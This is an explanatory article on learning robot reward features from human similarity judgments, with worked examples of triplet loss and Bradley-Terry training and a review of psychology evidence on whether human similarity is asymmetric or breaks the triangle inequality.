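# Can human similarity judgments ground learned reward features when human similarity is not a metric?

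## How are reward features learned from similarity judgments?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a robot or software agent can acquire its goal from people. The goal is represented by a reward function, which scores behaviours. An algorithm adjusts this function until higher scores match what a person wants, so nobody writes it by hand. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the function's inputs, because a person cares about only a handful of the thousands of measurable things about a robot's movement, and the algorithm has to find out which. One proposal is to ask people which behaviours are similar, use their answers to build a map on which similar behaviours lie close together, and learn the reward from positions on that map.

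*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this idea for robot behaviour, starts with the example of a home robot that brings coffee. On some days, the robot should carry a favourite mug low over the table so that the mug survives a slip. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception, so it should carry the mug well above the table. It should usually keep away from the laptop, but if the mug holds only an espresso shot, it can stay near the laptop and leave the rest of the table free. The person's preferences change from day to day, but they always depend on height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each of these is a feature, a property of a behaviour that a reward can depend on. A trajectory is the record of one behaviour as a sequence of states from start to finish.

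In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper from MIT and New York University, uses this form, which for two features comes to

R(A) = θ₁ · f₁(A) + θ₂ · f₂(A)

where A is a trajectory, f₁ its height above the table, f₂ its distance from the laptop, and the θs are the weights. A negative θ₁ gives the robot that carries the mug low, a positive θ₁ the one that carries it high. If somebody has already listed the right features, learning the reward comes down to estimating a few weights.

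### What preferences leave open

The usual evidence for those weights is the preference query, a question that shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. People generally find this easier than grading a single trajectory on a scale, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and their answers come out less biased and more consistent. To connect answers with scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

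P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A is one point ahead, and 0.95 when A is three points ahead. The model thus allows for mistakes, which are more likely when the scores are close. Training adjusts the reward function to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

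Each answer carries at most one bit of information and includes no reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward function that scores redness fits these answers exactly as well as one that scores size, but it fails when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one. Researchers call a correlation spurious when it holds in the training data but isn't the reason for anyone's choice.

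Hwang and colleagues simulated this situation with cubes on a table. A reward learned by plain Bradley-Terry training gave the preferred trajectory the higher score in 98% of new pairs with the old colour scheme. When they swapped the colours, the figure fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17% because the reward relied on colour and ranked most pairs backwards.

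The colour scheme there is contrived, but more varied data may not cure the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on more than 52,000 simulated preferences for each of several tasks, including feeding a patient with a spoon. The feeding reward agreed with 97.6% of the preferences held back for testing, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

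The robot failed because the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth rather than the distance between them. Nearly all the training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where the two shrink together. The reward therefore kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The failing robot received an average reward of 277 and the successful one 124, which rules out the explanation that the robot trained badly on a sound reward. In another task, reaching for a target, Tien and colleagues found that performance improved as they removed irrelevant variables from the input.

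Reward models for chatbots have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies response length and stylistic bias as properties that can raise a learned score without improving the answer.

### Teaching the features first

In all these cases, the same answers have to determine both which features matter and how much each one matters. The alternative is to determine the features first. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) say these features should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person and nothing else.

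An engineer can write the list of features by hand, but nobody foresees everything a user may care about. Users can help repair the list. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, when a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop as something to avoid, broadens that feature to all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) starts from a given list and learns how the influence of each feature, such as the angle of a cup, varies with the situation.

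Another family of methods does not use a list of named features. These methods train a neural network to compute an embedding, written φ, which is a learned map from each behaviour to a point given by several numbers. The designer decides how many numbers there are, but nobody names them, and a feature such as height above the table may be spread over several. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes this approach. Each user supplies only a few noisy labels, so the method first trains an encoder on observations from the whole population of users and then learns a reward on top of it.

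An embedding trained without human guidance may not match what people care about, as Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey of such methods, so the training needs some signal about human concerns. Similarity judgments could provide that signal. Kaufmann and colleagues class them as feedback used to learn a representation, before other feedback is used to learn the reward.

### Similarity as distance

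Psychologists were turning similarity judgments into maps long before roboticists took an interest. The standard tool is multidimensional scaling, which, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, describe it, places items in a space of few dimensions so that the distance between two items is smaller the more similar people judge them to be. The exercise presupposes that dissimilarity behaves like a distance, and mathematicians have a definition for that. A distance d is a metric if it obeys three rules for all points A, B and C:

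- Identity: d(A, B) is zero if A and B are the same point, and positive otherwise. York is no distance from York and some distance from everywhere else.
- Symmetry: d(A, B) = d(B, A). In a straight line, Leeds is as far from York as York is from Leeds.
- Triangle inequality: d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). A detour through York never makes the trip from Leeds to Hull shorter than the straight line.

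Tversky (1977) explained in *Features of Similarity* what these axioms imply about similarity. The first implies that every object is as similar to itself as any other is to itself. Tversky's version, which he calls minimality, is slightly weaker than the rule above because it lets two different things lie at distance zero. Symmetry implies that A is as similar to B as B is to A. The triangle inequality implies that if A is quite similar to B, and B to C, then A and C cannot be very dissimilar.

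The form of the judgments also matters. A rating gives a pair a number, such as 7 out of 10. Ordinal data show only that A is more similar to B than C is to D, not by how much. Doubling or squaring every distance on a map would worsen its fit to a set of ratings but wouldn't change its fit to ordinal data. Tversky treats similarity as ordinal. Bobu and colleagues do too, reasoning that people are better at relative assessments than absolute ones. To answer "are these two similar?", a person would first have to choose their own threshold for similarity.

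### From answers to an embedding

*SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning) collects ordinal data through pick-two queries, in which a person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. Suppose A and B take quite different routes but both stay low over the table and far from the laptop, while C passes right over the laptop. If the person picks A and B, then A and B are closer to each other than either is to C. The choice doesn't determine whether A or B is closer to C.

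The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes the question slightly differently, as asking which of two trajectories is more similar to a third, the anchor. That would make it an anchored query. The pick-two query has no anchor, which affects the loss formula below.

A neural network computes φ. In the simpler of the two simulated worlds that Bobu and colleagues use, a small grid, the network takes 19 numbers describing a trajectory and returns 6. For the robot arm in their other world a trajectory consists of 21 states of 97 numbers each, 2,037 numbers in all. The distance between two trajectories is the squared straight-line distance between their points:

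d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²

The squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. It is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. This doesn't matter for ordinal data, because squaring never changes which of two distances is greater, so any answers that fit the squared distance also fit the ordinary one. Two different trajectories may also map to the same point and so have distance zero, which a metric does not allow. The method is designed to do this for behaviours that agree on everything a person cares about.

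Training then needs a penalty for embeddings that disagree with the answers. *SIRL* uses the triplet loss, which involves an anchor X, a positive example P that should lie near it and a negative example N that should lie farther off:

T(X, P, N) = max( d(X, P) − d(X, N) + α, 0 )

The loss is zero when the similar pair is closer than the dissimilar pair by at least the margin α. Otherwise, it grows with the shortfall. If α were zero, a useless embedding that maps every behaviour to the same point would have zero loss, because every distance would be zero. With a positive α, each term for that embedding has a loss of α. The margin does not measure how much more similar A and B are than the dissimilar pair, since people are not asked that. Any embedding that orders all the pairs correctly can meet any margin if it is scaled up enough.

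Since a pick-two query comes without an anchor, the two members of the chosen pair take the role in turn, and the full loss adds both terms over all queries:

L(φ) = Σ [ T(A, B, C) + T(B, A, C) ]

where in each query A and B are the chosen pair and C is the odd one out.

For example, suppose the embedding has two dimensions, α is 0.5, and early in training φ(A) = (0, 0), φ(B) = (2, 0) and φ(C) = (0, 1). The person has picked A and B as the similar pair, but the embedding places A closer to C. With A as anchor, the term is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. With B as anchor, it is 4 − 5 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the maximum raises to 0. The loss for the query is therefore 3.5, whereas a loss that used only B as anchor would be 0 despite the error.

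Training lowers the loss by stepping against its gradient. For these points the gradient is (−4, 2) at A, (4, 0) at B and (0, −2) at C, so a step size of 0.1 moves A to (0.4, −0.2), B to (1.6, 0) and C to (0, 1.2). A and B are now closer together, and C is farther from A.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| d(A, B), the chosen pair | 4 | 1.48 |
| d(A, C) | 1 | 2.12 |
| d(B, C) | 5 | 4 |
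| Term with A as anchor | 3.5 | 0 |
| Term with B as anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss for the query | 3.5 | 0 |

One step is enough here because each point can move independently. In practice, training changes the weights of the network that computes φ, so a step taken for one query also moves the points of trajectories in other queries and of trajectories nobody has judged. A limited number of answers can therefore shape a map of all possible behaviours, but a step that fits one answer can also worsen the fit to another.

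### From the embedding to a reward

With the embedding in place, Bobu and colleagues freeze φ and turn to preference queries. A second, smaller task remains: to learn a function that takes a point on the map and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, except that the reward now depends on the trajectory only through its embedding:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(φ(A))) / [exp(R(φ(A))) + exp(R(φ(B)))]

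The training penalty for each query, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. If the reward is simply the first coordinate minus the second (*SIRL* uses a small neural network instead), then for the points from the end of the example, A scores 0.6 and B scores 1.6. The predicted probability that the person prefers B is therefore 0.73. The penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers B and 1.31 if they prefer A, and training adjusts the reward to reduce this penalty.

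The same learned representation can support different reward functions for different people, or for one person whose preferences change when there is a steaming meal on the table. The similarity judgments are collected first, and many people can share the work of giving them. Each new preference should then take fewer questions to learn. Bobu and colleagues report gains of this kind over several alternatives, though they call the learned representations "far from perfect".

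### What the method takes for granted

Bobu and colleagues state two assumptions about the people who answer. The first is that behaviours will seem similar if the features that matter are similar, however much the movements differ in other ways. The second is that behaviours will seem different if even one of those features differs. The first assumption lets the embedding leave out the mug's route. The second keeps the laptop in the embedding, even for a person whose current preference has nothing to do with laptops. The supposed advantage over preference queries is that similarity judgments are made with no particular task in view, so they should reflect all the features that matter, whereas a preference may not depend on a feature that some other task will need.

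The assumptions don't determine the answer to many of the queries a person would face. Suppose A and B carry the mug at the same height, B and C keep the same distance from the laptop, and they differ in every other way. Every pair differs in at least one feature that matters, so by the second assumption no two of the three are similar, yet the person still has to pick a pair. The choice depends on how much height matters to that person at that moment compared with laptop distance. Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity becomes harder to judge when several important features change at once.

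The formula for d makes a stronger assumption, that each pair of behaviours can be given a single number that is the same in both directions and doesn't depend on which third behaviour is shown with them. In the simulations this holds by construction, because the simulated person computes four feature values for each trajectory and picks the two trajectories whose values are closest. Whether it holds for real people is an empirical question, and Tversky doubted it. He argued that for things like faces, countries and personalities, comparing features may describe the judgment better than computing a distance. The triplet loss will fit a distance to whatever answers it receives, so if the people who gave those answers were not judging by distance, it is unclear what the embedding has learned and whether a reward can still be based on it.

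## Is human similarity asymmetric?

Symmetry is the easiest of the metric rules to test. Researchers ask one group of people how similar North Korea is to China and another group how similar China is to North Korea. If people judge similarity by distance, the average ratings should match. Tversky reported that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers still cite the example, but the effect is small, and later researchers have had trouble replicating it.

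### The original evidence

The ratings come from an experiment in *Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978). Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico, and checked that people in a separate group agreed on which one it was. Two groups of 77 Israeli students then rated the similarity of every pair from 1 (no similarity) to 20 (maximal similarity). The groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders, so each student judged each pair in only one direction. The prominent country came first in about half of each group's pairs, so that one group giving higher ratings overall could not create a false asymmetry.

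Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher for questions like "how similar is Mexico to the USA?" than for questions like "how similar is the USA to Mexico?". With 154 raters, a gap of that size would rarely arise by chance. When Tversky and Gati asked smaller groups how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed, as expected. Raters judged the prominent country to be more different from its partner than the partner was from it, by 0.63 points. Tversky and Gati also found a gap of 0.56 points in rated similarity for pairs of geometric figures in which one figure was better formed or more complex.

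People showed a much stronger asymmetry when they chose between two sentences. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. But this is a preference for a wording, and a person can find one sentence more natural while judging the countries equally similar in both directions.

Some of Tversky's evidence for asymmetry doesn't involve sentences. In one experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

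Tversky found a similar pattern in older data from 598 people who had listened to pairs of Morse code signals. On average, they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to confuse two signals when the shorter one came first. The listeners weren't given a standard to compare with, and Tversky inferred from the result which signal they were comparing with the other. The data therefore show that order matters, but they don't test a prediction about which order causes more confusion.

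### The contrast model

Tversky's explanation does without distance. In the contrast model, each item is a set of features, which here means anything a person may notice about it, from a curved outline to a form of government. Similarity rises with the features that two items share and falls with their distinctive features, the ones that only one of them has:

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

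A and B are the feature sets of the items a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures salience, or how much a set of features stands out to the person. Tversky's weights θ, α and β are unrelated to the reward weights θ and the triplet-loss margin α.

In the statement "a is similar to b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky's focusing hypothesis assumes that people attend more to the subject, so its distinctive features count more than the referent's (α > β).

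Tversky and Gati illustrate it with a toy train and a real one. The real train is the prototype, the standard example of its kind, and the toy is a variant. Suppose that the features they share have a salience of 6. The toy has few features of its own, with a salience of 1, while the real train has an engine, passengers and a timetable, with a salience of 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

- Toy train to real train: 6 − 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 5 = 4.2
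- Real train to toy train: 6 − 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.8

Similarity is therefore higher when the variant is the subject and the prototype is the referent. Subtracting one direction from the other gives the general rule:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) · [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

The difference disappears if either factor is zero. Asymmetry therefore requires both a directional question and two items whose distinctive features differ in salience. If a researcher asks how similar the trains are to each other, neither train is the subject, so the two weights should be equal. With both weights at 0.5, the similarity is 3 whichever train comes first.

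### Attempts to find it again

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to test whether asymmetry depends on rating one kind of thing at a time, but to their surprise they found no asymmetry. In their first experiment, 84 students rated the similarity of 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals from 1 to 9, each pair in one direction only. A separate group had judged which animal in each pair was bigger or more ferocious, and which country was larger or more populous. The mean rating for animals was 4.88 in both directions. For countries it was 5.48 with the prominent country as referent and 5.39 in the other direction, a difference well within what chance would produce. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's list. Asking about similarity "with respect to size" produced no asymmetry either.

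A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 pairs such as zebra and skunk, again found no asymmetry in the ratings. But other measures showed that direction affected how people compared the items. Some of the students listed the features that came to mind as they rated. For similarity questions, they listed an average of 57.1 distinctive features per pair for the subject and 51.1 for the referent, and the subject had more in 23 of 29 pairs. A separate group had reliable preferences about which item should come second in 8 of the 30 pairs, where chance would produce about 3. People seem to attend more to the subject, as Tversky supposed, but this did not change their ratings.

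Aguilar and Medin found a rating asymmetry only in their third experiment. They used 12 pairs in which one item was clearly prominent and asked each person about both directions, one straight after the other. The mean rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as referent and 3.97 with it as subject. This design controls for differences between people, but it may also create the asymmetry, because someone who sees a question reversed right after answering it may conclude that the researcher expects a different answer.

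The gaps are easier to compare as shares of the rating scale's full range. A negative number means the gap was in the opposite direction from Tversky's prediction.

| Items rated | Directions each person rated | Gap in points | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 country pairs, 1978 | One | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| 16 pairs of figures, 1978 | One | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Country pairs, 1999 | One | 0.09 | 1.1% |
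| Animal pairs, 1999 | One | 0.00 | 0% |
| 30 mixed pairs, 1999, without feature listing | One | −0.06 | −0.8% |
| 12 selected pairs, 1999 | Both | 0.25 | 3.1% |

Even the original gaps are small, as Tversky and Gati acknowledged. They thought a map based on distance could still usefully describe similarity data, much as surveyors use plane geometry on a round earth.

A much larger replication project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), also counts against the effect. It repeated 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, with about half of the samples taking part in any one study. One of the 28 was a similarity experiment by Tversky and Gati, apparently the one on direction. FORRT's *Studies of Similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with an overall effect near zero and in the opposite direction to the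 original.

A defender of the contrast model could reply that it predicts asymmetry only when the person answering finds one item more salient. Aguilar and Medin's Michigan students agreed on which item was more prominent 70% of the time on average, compared with 92% in the original study. This lower agreement could explain the null result for the 30 mixed pairs. The explanation is less convincing for the animals because people agreed firmly about their size, although a bigger animal isn't necessarily more salient.

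### Colours and birds

People know a lot about countries, and what they know varies. *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments* (Epping, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) used plain patches of colour instead. People saw one patch for a quarter of a second, then a second patch after a quarter-second gap, and rated how similar the first was to the second. The analysis covers 40 people, who rated every pair of nine colours four times in each order. Order made a difference at the usual 5% significance level for six of the 36 pairs of different colours, where chance alone would produce about two. Two of the six remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

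The direction of the asymmetry is also a problem for Tversky's account. In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to show on a board how far apart two colours felt, and found that an off-red was closer to pure red than pure red was to the off-red. The newer data tend to show the reverse, with pure red, green and blue more similar to the other colours than the other colours are to them.

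Other experiments that Epping and colleagues review also produced conflicting results. Roberson and colleagues (2007) tested facial expressions and got results consistent with Rosch's. Best and Goldstone (2019) varied the colour of faces and found the opposite in two of three experiments. Polk and colleagues (2002) found that a rarely shown colour was more similar to a frequently shown one than the reverse, which matched Rosch's pattern in some cases but not others.

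Salience could reconcile these results only if researchers could measure it beforehand. Epping and colleagues tried two measures based on the colours' screen values, and each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the asymmetries.

They also fitted several models and preferred one that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two comparisons can matter. Its better fit is weak evidence for asymmetry, because the best-fitting version gives the same rating for red then orange as for orange then red. It predicts a rating from the angle between the two colours and a parameter, set for each person, for how much the first patch counts relative to the second. Swapping the colours changes neither of these.

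Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, looked for asymmetry in data much closer to those used in reward learning. People saw a photograph of a bird, the query, and chose the more similar of two others, which makes this an anchored query. Some chose the two most similar out of eight instead. The choices yielded 112,784 comparisons among 208 photographs. An image classifier turned each photograph into a list of numbers z, and the model scored the similarity of a query q to a reference r as

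s(q, r) = z_qᵀ W z_r

where W is a table of weights that sets how much each number for the query counts in combination with each number for the reference. Without any learned weights, the model predicted 67.8% of the choices. With W free to take any values, including ones that make s(q, r) differ from s(r, q), it predicted up to 90.3%. A version of W that forces the two scores to be equal did worse than the free one, though Attarian and colleagues plot the gap without stating its size. They conclude that human similarity is asymmetric.

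The comparison does not isolate asymmetry, though. The restricted W has the form VᵀV, which makes the scores symmetric and also rules out any dimension on which a match lowers the similarity. The free version lifts both restrictions and has about twice as many adjustable weights. Neither version is a distance. The squared distance between x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y, and the restricted version uses only the last term. A distance might have predicted the choices better than the restricted version.

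A more direct test would use three photographs, each serving once as the query. Suppose that people choose B over C when the query is A, C over A when it is B, and A over B when it is C. If similarity were symmetric, these circular choices would mean that AB is more similar than AC, BC more similar than AB, and AC more similar than BC, which is impossible. Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, so researchers would need to ask repeatedly and check whether circular choices occur more often than that. Attarian and colleagues do not report how often they occur.

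### What asymmetry would mean for distance

Even a real asymmetry would not have to abolish the distance. Nosofsky showed in 1991 how to keep a symmetric distance and add a bias for each item. In the version that Epping and colleagues use, leaving out an optional weight for direction, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = bias(b) · exp(−c · d(a, b))

where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the exponential term for China and North Korea is 0.5, and the biases are 1.2 for China and 0.9 for North Korea, then North Korea's similarity to China is 0.60 and China's similarity to North Korea is 0.45. The distance between them is the same both ways. The weakness of this account is that the biases come from the data, so it can accommodate an asymmetry in either direction without having predicted it.

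Krumhansl's density model, from 1978, does predict a direction. It supposes that people make finer distinctions where there are many similar items, which stretches distances in crowded regions:

d′(a, b) = d(a, b) + u · N(a) + v · N(b)

Here d is again an ordinary symmetric distance, N(a) measures how crowded the region around a is, and u and v are weights. If people attend more to the subject, u is greater than v, and the distance from an item in a crowded region to one in a sparse region is greater than the distance in the other direction. Krumhansl supported the model by reanalysing older data, in which crowding was correlated with other properties such as typicality.

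Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, varied crowding directly. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Nine ellipses were the same for everyone, and three more crowded around one target ellipse for half the students and around a different target for the rest. Under the density hypothesis, crowding should have made a target less similar to the other ellipses, but the small difference was in the opposite direction and within chance. Across six experiments, Corter found no effect of density on ratings or on same-or-different judgments. Density did affect identification, in which a person sees one item and chooses its name from a set. Density therefore looks like a poor explanation for asymmetric ratings.

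The contrast model seems to make a cleaner break with distance, but the break is less complete than it looks. Suppose that saliences add up, as Tversky assumes in parts of his paper. Let D(a, b) be the total salience of the features that a and b do not share. D is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, because any feature that separates a from c must also separate a from b or b from c. With k standing for θ + α + β, the contrast model can be rewritten as

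S(a, b) = −(k/2) · D(a, b) + (k/2 − α) · f(A) + (k/2 − β) · f(B)

For the trains, k is 2, D is 6, and the full feature sets have saliences of 7 (toy) and 11 (real train). The similarity of the toy to the real train is −6 + 0.2 · 7 + 0.8 · 11 = 4.2, as before. So when saliences are fixed and additive, Tversky's model amounts to a distance plus a term for each item, and asymmetry alone cannot show that people compare features rather than distances.

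Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) instead treat similarity as generalization, or how likely one item is to have a property if another item has it. To connect Tversky's features with probabilities, they use a version of his model that divides the salience of the shared features by the sum of that salience and the weighted salience of the distinctive features. They give the subject's distinctive features a weight of 0 and the referent's a weight of 1, whereas Tversky gives the subject's more weight. In the train example, the toy's similarity to the real train becomes 6/(6 + 5), or 0.55, and the real train's similarity to the toy becomes 6/(6 + 1), or 0.86. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, objects that their account gets the direction of the asymmetry wrong.

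Gentner treats the opposite pattern as the normal finding, but the objection is weakened because the direction of the asymmetry is not well established: replications have failed and the colour results conflict. The generalization account includes spatial models of similarity as one case, so it allows an underlying metric but doesn't require one.

### Which questions show it

The evidence for asymmetry is strongest when people choose between sentences, but that task is the least informative about similarity itself. When people rate how similar a named subject is to a named referent, the reported differences between the two directions range from zero to about 3% of the scale, and the best-powered replication attempt found no asymmetry. In a task where people see letters for an instant and know the standard beforehand, error rates differ by about five percentage points between the two directions.

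An anchored query asks for a comparison with a named item, so the contrast model allows asymmetry there. But if the asymmetry comes only from item biases added to a symmetric similarity, the answers can't form the circle described for the birds, because each item in the circle would be chosen once and rejected once, and its bias would cancel. Some symmetric similarity measure will then fit the answers, but it may not be the original distance, and an embedding trained on them may encode the biases.

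The pick-two query that Bobu and colleagues use has no subject or referent. Picking A and B doesn't indicate whether A is more similar to B than B is to A, and the contrast model predicts no difference in this case. The order in which people watch the trajectories could still affect their answers, as the order of the signals did for the Morse listeners, who received no instruction to compare one signal with the other. But an effect of a few percentage points, in a direction that varies between studies, gives little reason to reject a distance fitted to pick-two answers. A stronger objection would have to come from the triangle inequality or from context.

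## Does human similarity violate the triangle inequality?

Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two countries are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia, at least in the 1970s, because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky, who based this example on one by the philosopher William James, thought it suggested that the perceived distance from Jamaica to Russia exceeds the distance from Jamaica to Cuba plus the distance from Cuba to Russia, which would violate the triangle inequality. But he added that such examples "do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality". Testing the inequality requires comparing one distance with the sum of two others, and if people only judge which pair is more similar, their judgments don't provide distances that can be added.

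### Why rankings cannot refute it

Suppose the dissimilarity is 1 between Jamaica and Cuba, 1 between Cuba and Russia, and 4 between Jamaica and Russia. These numbers violate the triangle inequality because 1 + 1 is less than 4. Adding 2 to each number gives 3, 3 and 6, which satisfy the inequality because 3 + 3 equals 6. Jamaica and Russia are still the most dissimilar pair and the other two pairs are still tied, so judgments about which pair is more similar can't distinguish the two sets of numbers.

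The same repair works for any data. Adding a constant c to every dissimilarity changes the gap between the detour and the direct route as follows:

[d(A, B) + c] + [d(B, C) + c] − [d(A, C) + c] = [d(A, B) + d(B, C) − d(A, C)] + c

Adding a constant c to every dissimilarity lengthens a two-leg detour by 2c but the direct route by only c. If c is at least the largest amount by which any detour is shorter than its direct route, every triplet then satisfies the triangle inequality. Adding c doesn't change the differences between dissimilarities, so Tversky's caution extends to interval data, in which a gap of two points means the same everywhere on the scale but the zero point is arbitrary.

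Bilu and Linial (2005), in *Monotone Maps, Sphericity and Bounded Second Eigenvalue*, prove more generally that any strict ranking of pairs by distance can be reproduced by a metric. They give each pair a distance of 1 plus a small amount that follows the ranking. If no distance is greater than 2, the triangle inequality holds, because every detour is at least 2 and so can't be shorter than the direct route.

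Pick-two and anchored queries both produce ordinal data, so their answers can conflict with every metric only if they are circular, like the choices described earlier for three bird photographs. If the answers are not circular, the pairs can be ranked in a single order, and some metric fits that order. The triangle inequality alone therefore places no further constraint on these answers.

### What rankings can refute

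As the constant that repairs the violations grows, the distances become nearly equal, and keeping many points equally far apart requires many dimensions. Three points can all be the same distance apart in a plane and four in three-dimensional space, but each further point needs one more dimension. Rankings can therefore rule out a map with few dimensions, even though they can't rule out distance metrics in general.

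*Some boundary conditions for a monotone analysis of symmetric matrices* (Lingoes, 1971) gives a simplified proof of Louis Guttman's theorem that n − 2 dimensions are enough to reproduce any ranking of the dissimilarities among n items, whether or not the original numbers form a metric. The six-dimensional grid-world embedding in *SIRL* could therefore match any ranking of the distances among eight trajectories if training could place each point freely.

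Bilu and Linial prove that for a large set of n items, almost every ranking of all the distances between them needs about n/2 dimensions. The number of possible rankings grows so fast with n that maps with few dimensions can produce only a tiny fraction of them. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (Chatziafratis and Indyk, 2023) shows that preserving all the comparisons can still require n/2 dimensions when only pairs that share an item are compared, as in an anchored query.

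Human judgments are far from random rankings, so these results don't predict how badly a six-dimensional map would fit them. But having too few dimensions can severely reduce a map's accuracy. For any D of 240 or more, *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) constructs sets of anchored answers that some map in D dimensions satisfies completely. Every map with less than a certain fixed fraction of D dimensions satisfies little more than half of them, and placing the items at random along a line would satisfy half.

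Arvanitakis and colleagues generate the answers in their construction at random, but a map with enough dimensions can still satisfy them all if there aren't too many per item. A perfect fit to a small set of answers is therefore poor evidence that the people who gave them were judging by distance.

A more specific sign of too few dimensions is that one item is the nearest neighbour of many others. Suppose people find each of a dozen fruits more similar to the general idea of "fruit" than to any other fruit on the list. If two fruits both have "fruit" as their nearest neighbour, the line between them is the longest side of the triangle they form with "fruit", so the angle at "fruit" is more than 60 degrees. At most five such angles fit around a point, so on a two-dimensional map "fruit" can be the nearest neighbour of at most five fruits. Tversky, Rinott and Newman explored a statistic based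 on this kind of count as a check on multidimensional scaling in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*. The check is less useful for maps with more dimensions, because the number of items that can share a nearest neighbour grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### A test with one more assumption

Testing the triangle inequality requires an assumption that prevents violations from being removed by adding a constant to every distance. *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (Tversky and Gati, 1982) assumes segmental additivity, which means that distances add up along a straight line. If M lies on the line from A to C, then d(A, M) + d(M, C) = d(A, C). Adding a constant to every distance would break this equation, because the left side would increase by twice as much as the right.

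Two attributes are separable if people can easily judge one while ignoring the other, as with size and colour. Hue and saturation are integral, meaning that each interferes with judgments of the other. Tversky and Gati's coincidence hypothesis is that objects that differ on two separable attributes seem more dissimilar than their differences on each attribute would imply.

Their stimuli included house plants, and a simplified example with plants shows how rankings can test the two assumptions together. Plant A is short with narrow leaves, C is tall with broad leaves, and M is halfway between them in both respects. Plant K is as tall as C but has leaves as narrow as A's. If M lies on the straight route from A to C, the route through M is exactly as long as the direct distance, and by the triangle inequality the route through K can't be shorter. So K can't be closer than M to both A and C.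 If people judge K to be more similar than M is to both A and C, at least one assumption is false.

Tversky and Gati ran studies with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. The measures included ratings of similarity and dissimilarity, classification, inference and recognition errors, and all of them supported the hypothesis. The size of the effect depended on how separable the attributes were, how obvious it was that the objects varied along two dimensions, and how easily people could tell the levels of each dimension apart.

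The result is awkward for the usual formulas for distance. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021), in *REFRESH*, discuss it using a family of formulas that, without attribute weights, comes to

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r)^(1/r)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of two objects on attribute i. Setting r = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance. Setting r = 1 gives the city-block distance, which adds up the differences. The table puts the four plants at A = (1, 1), M = (2, 2), C = (3, 3) and K = (3, 1), where the numbers stand for height and leaf width. The last column uses r = 1/2 but leaves out the final power of 1/r.

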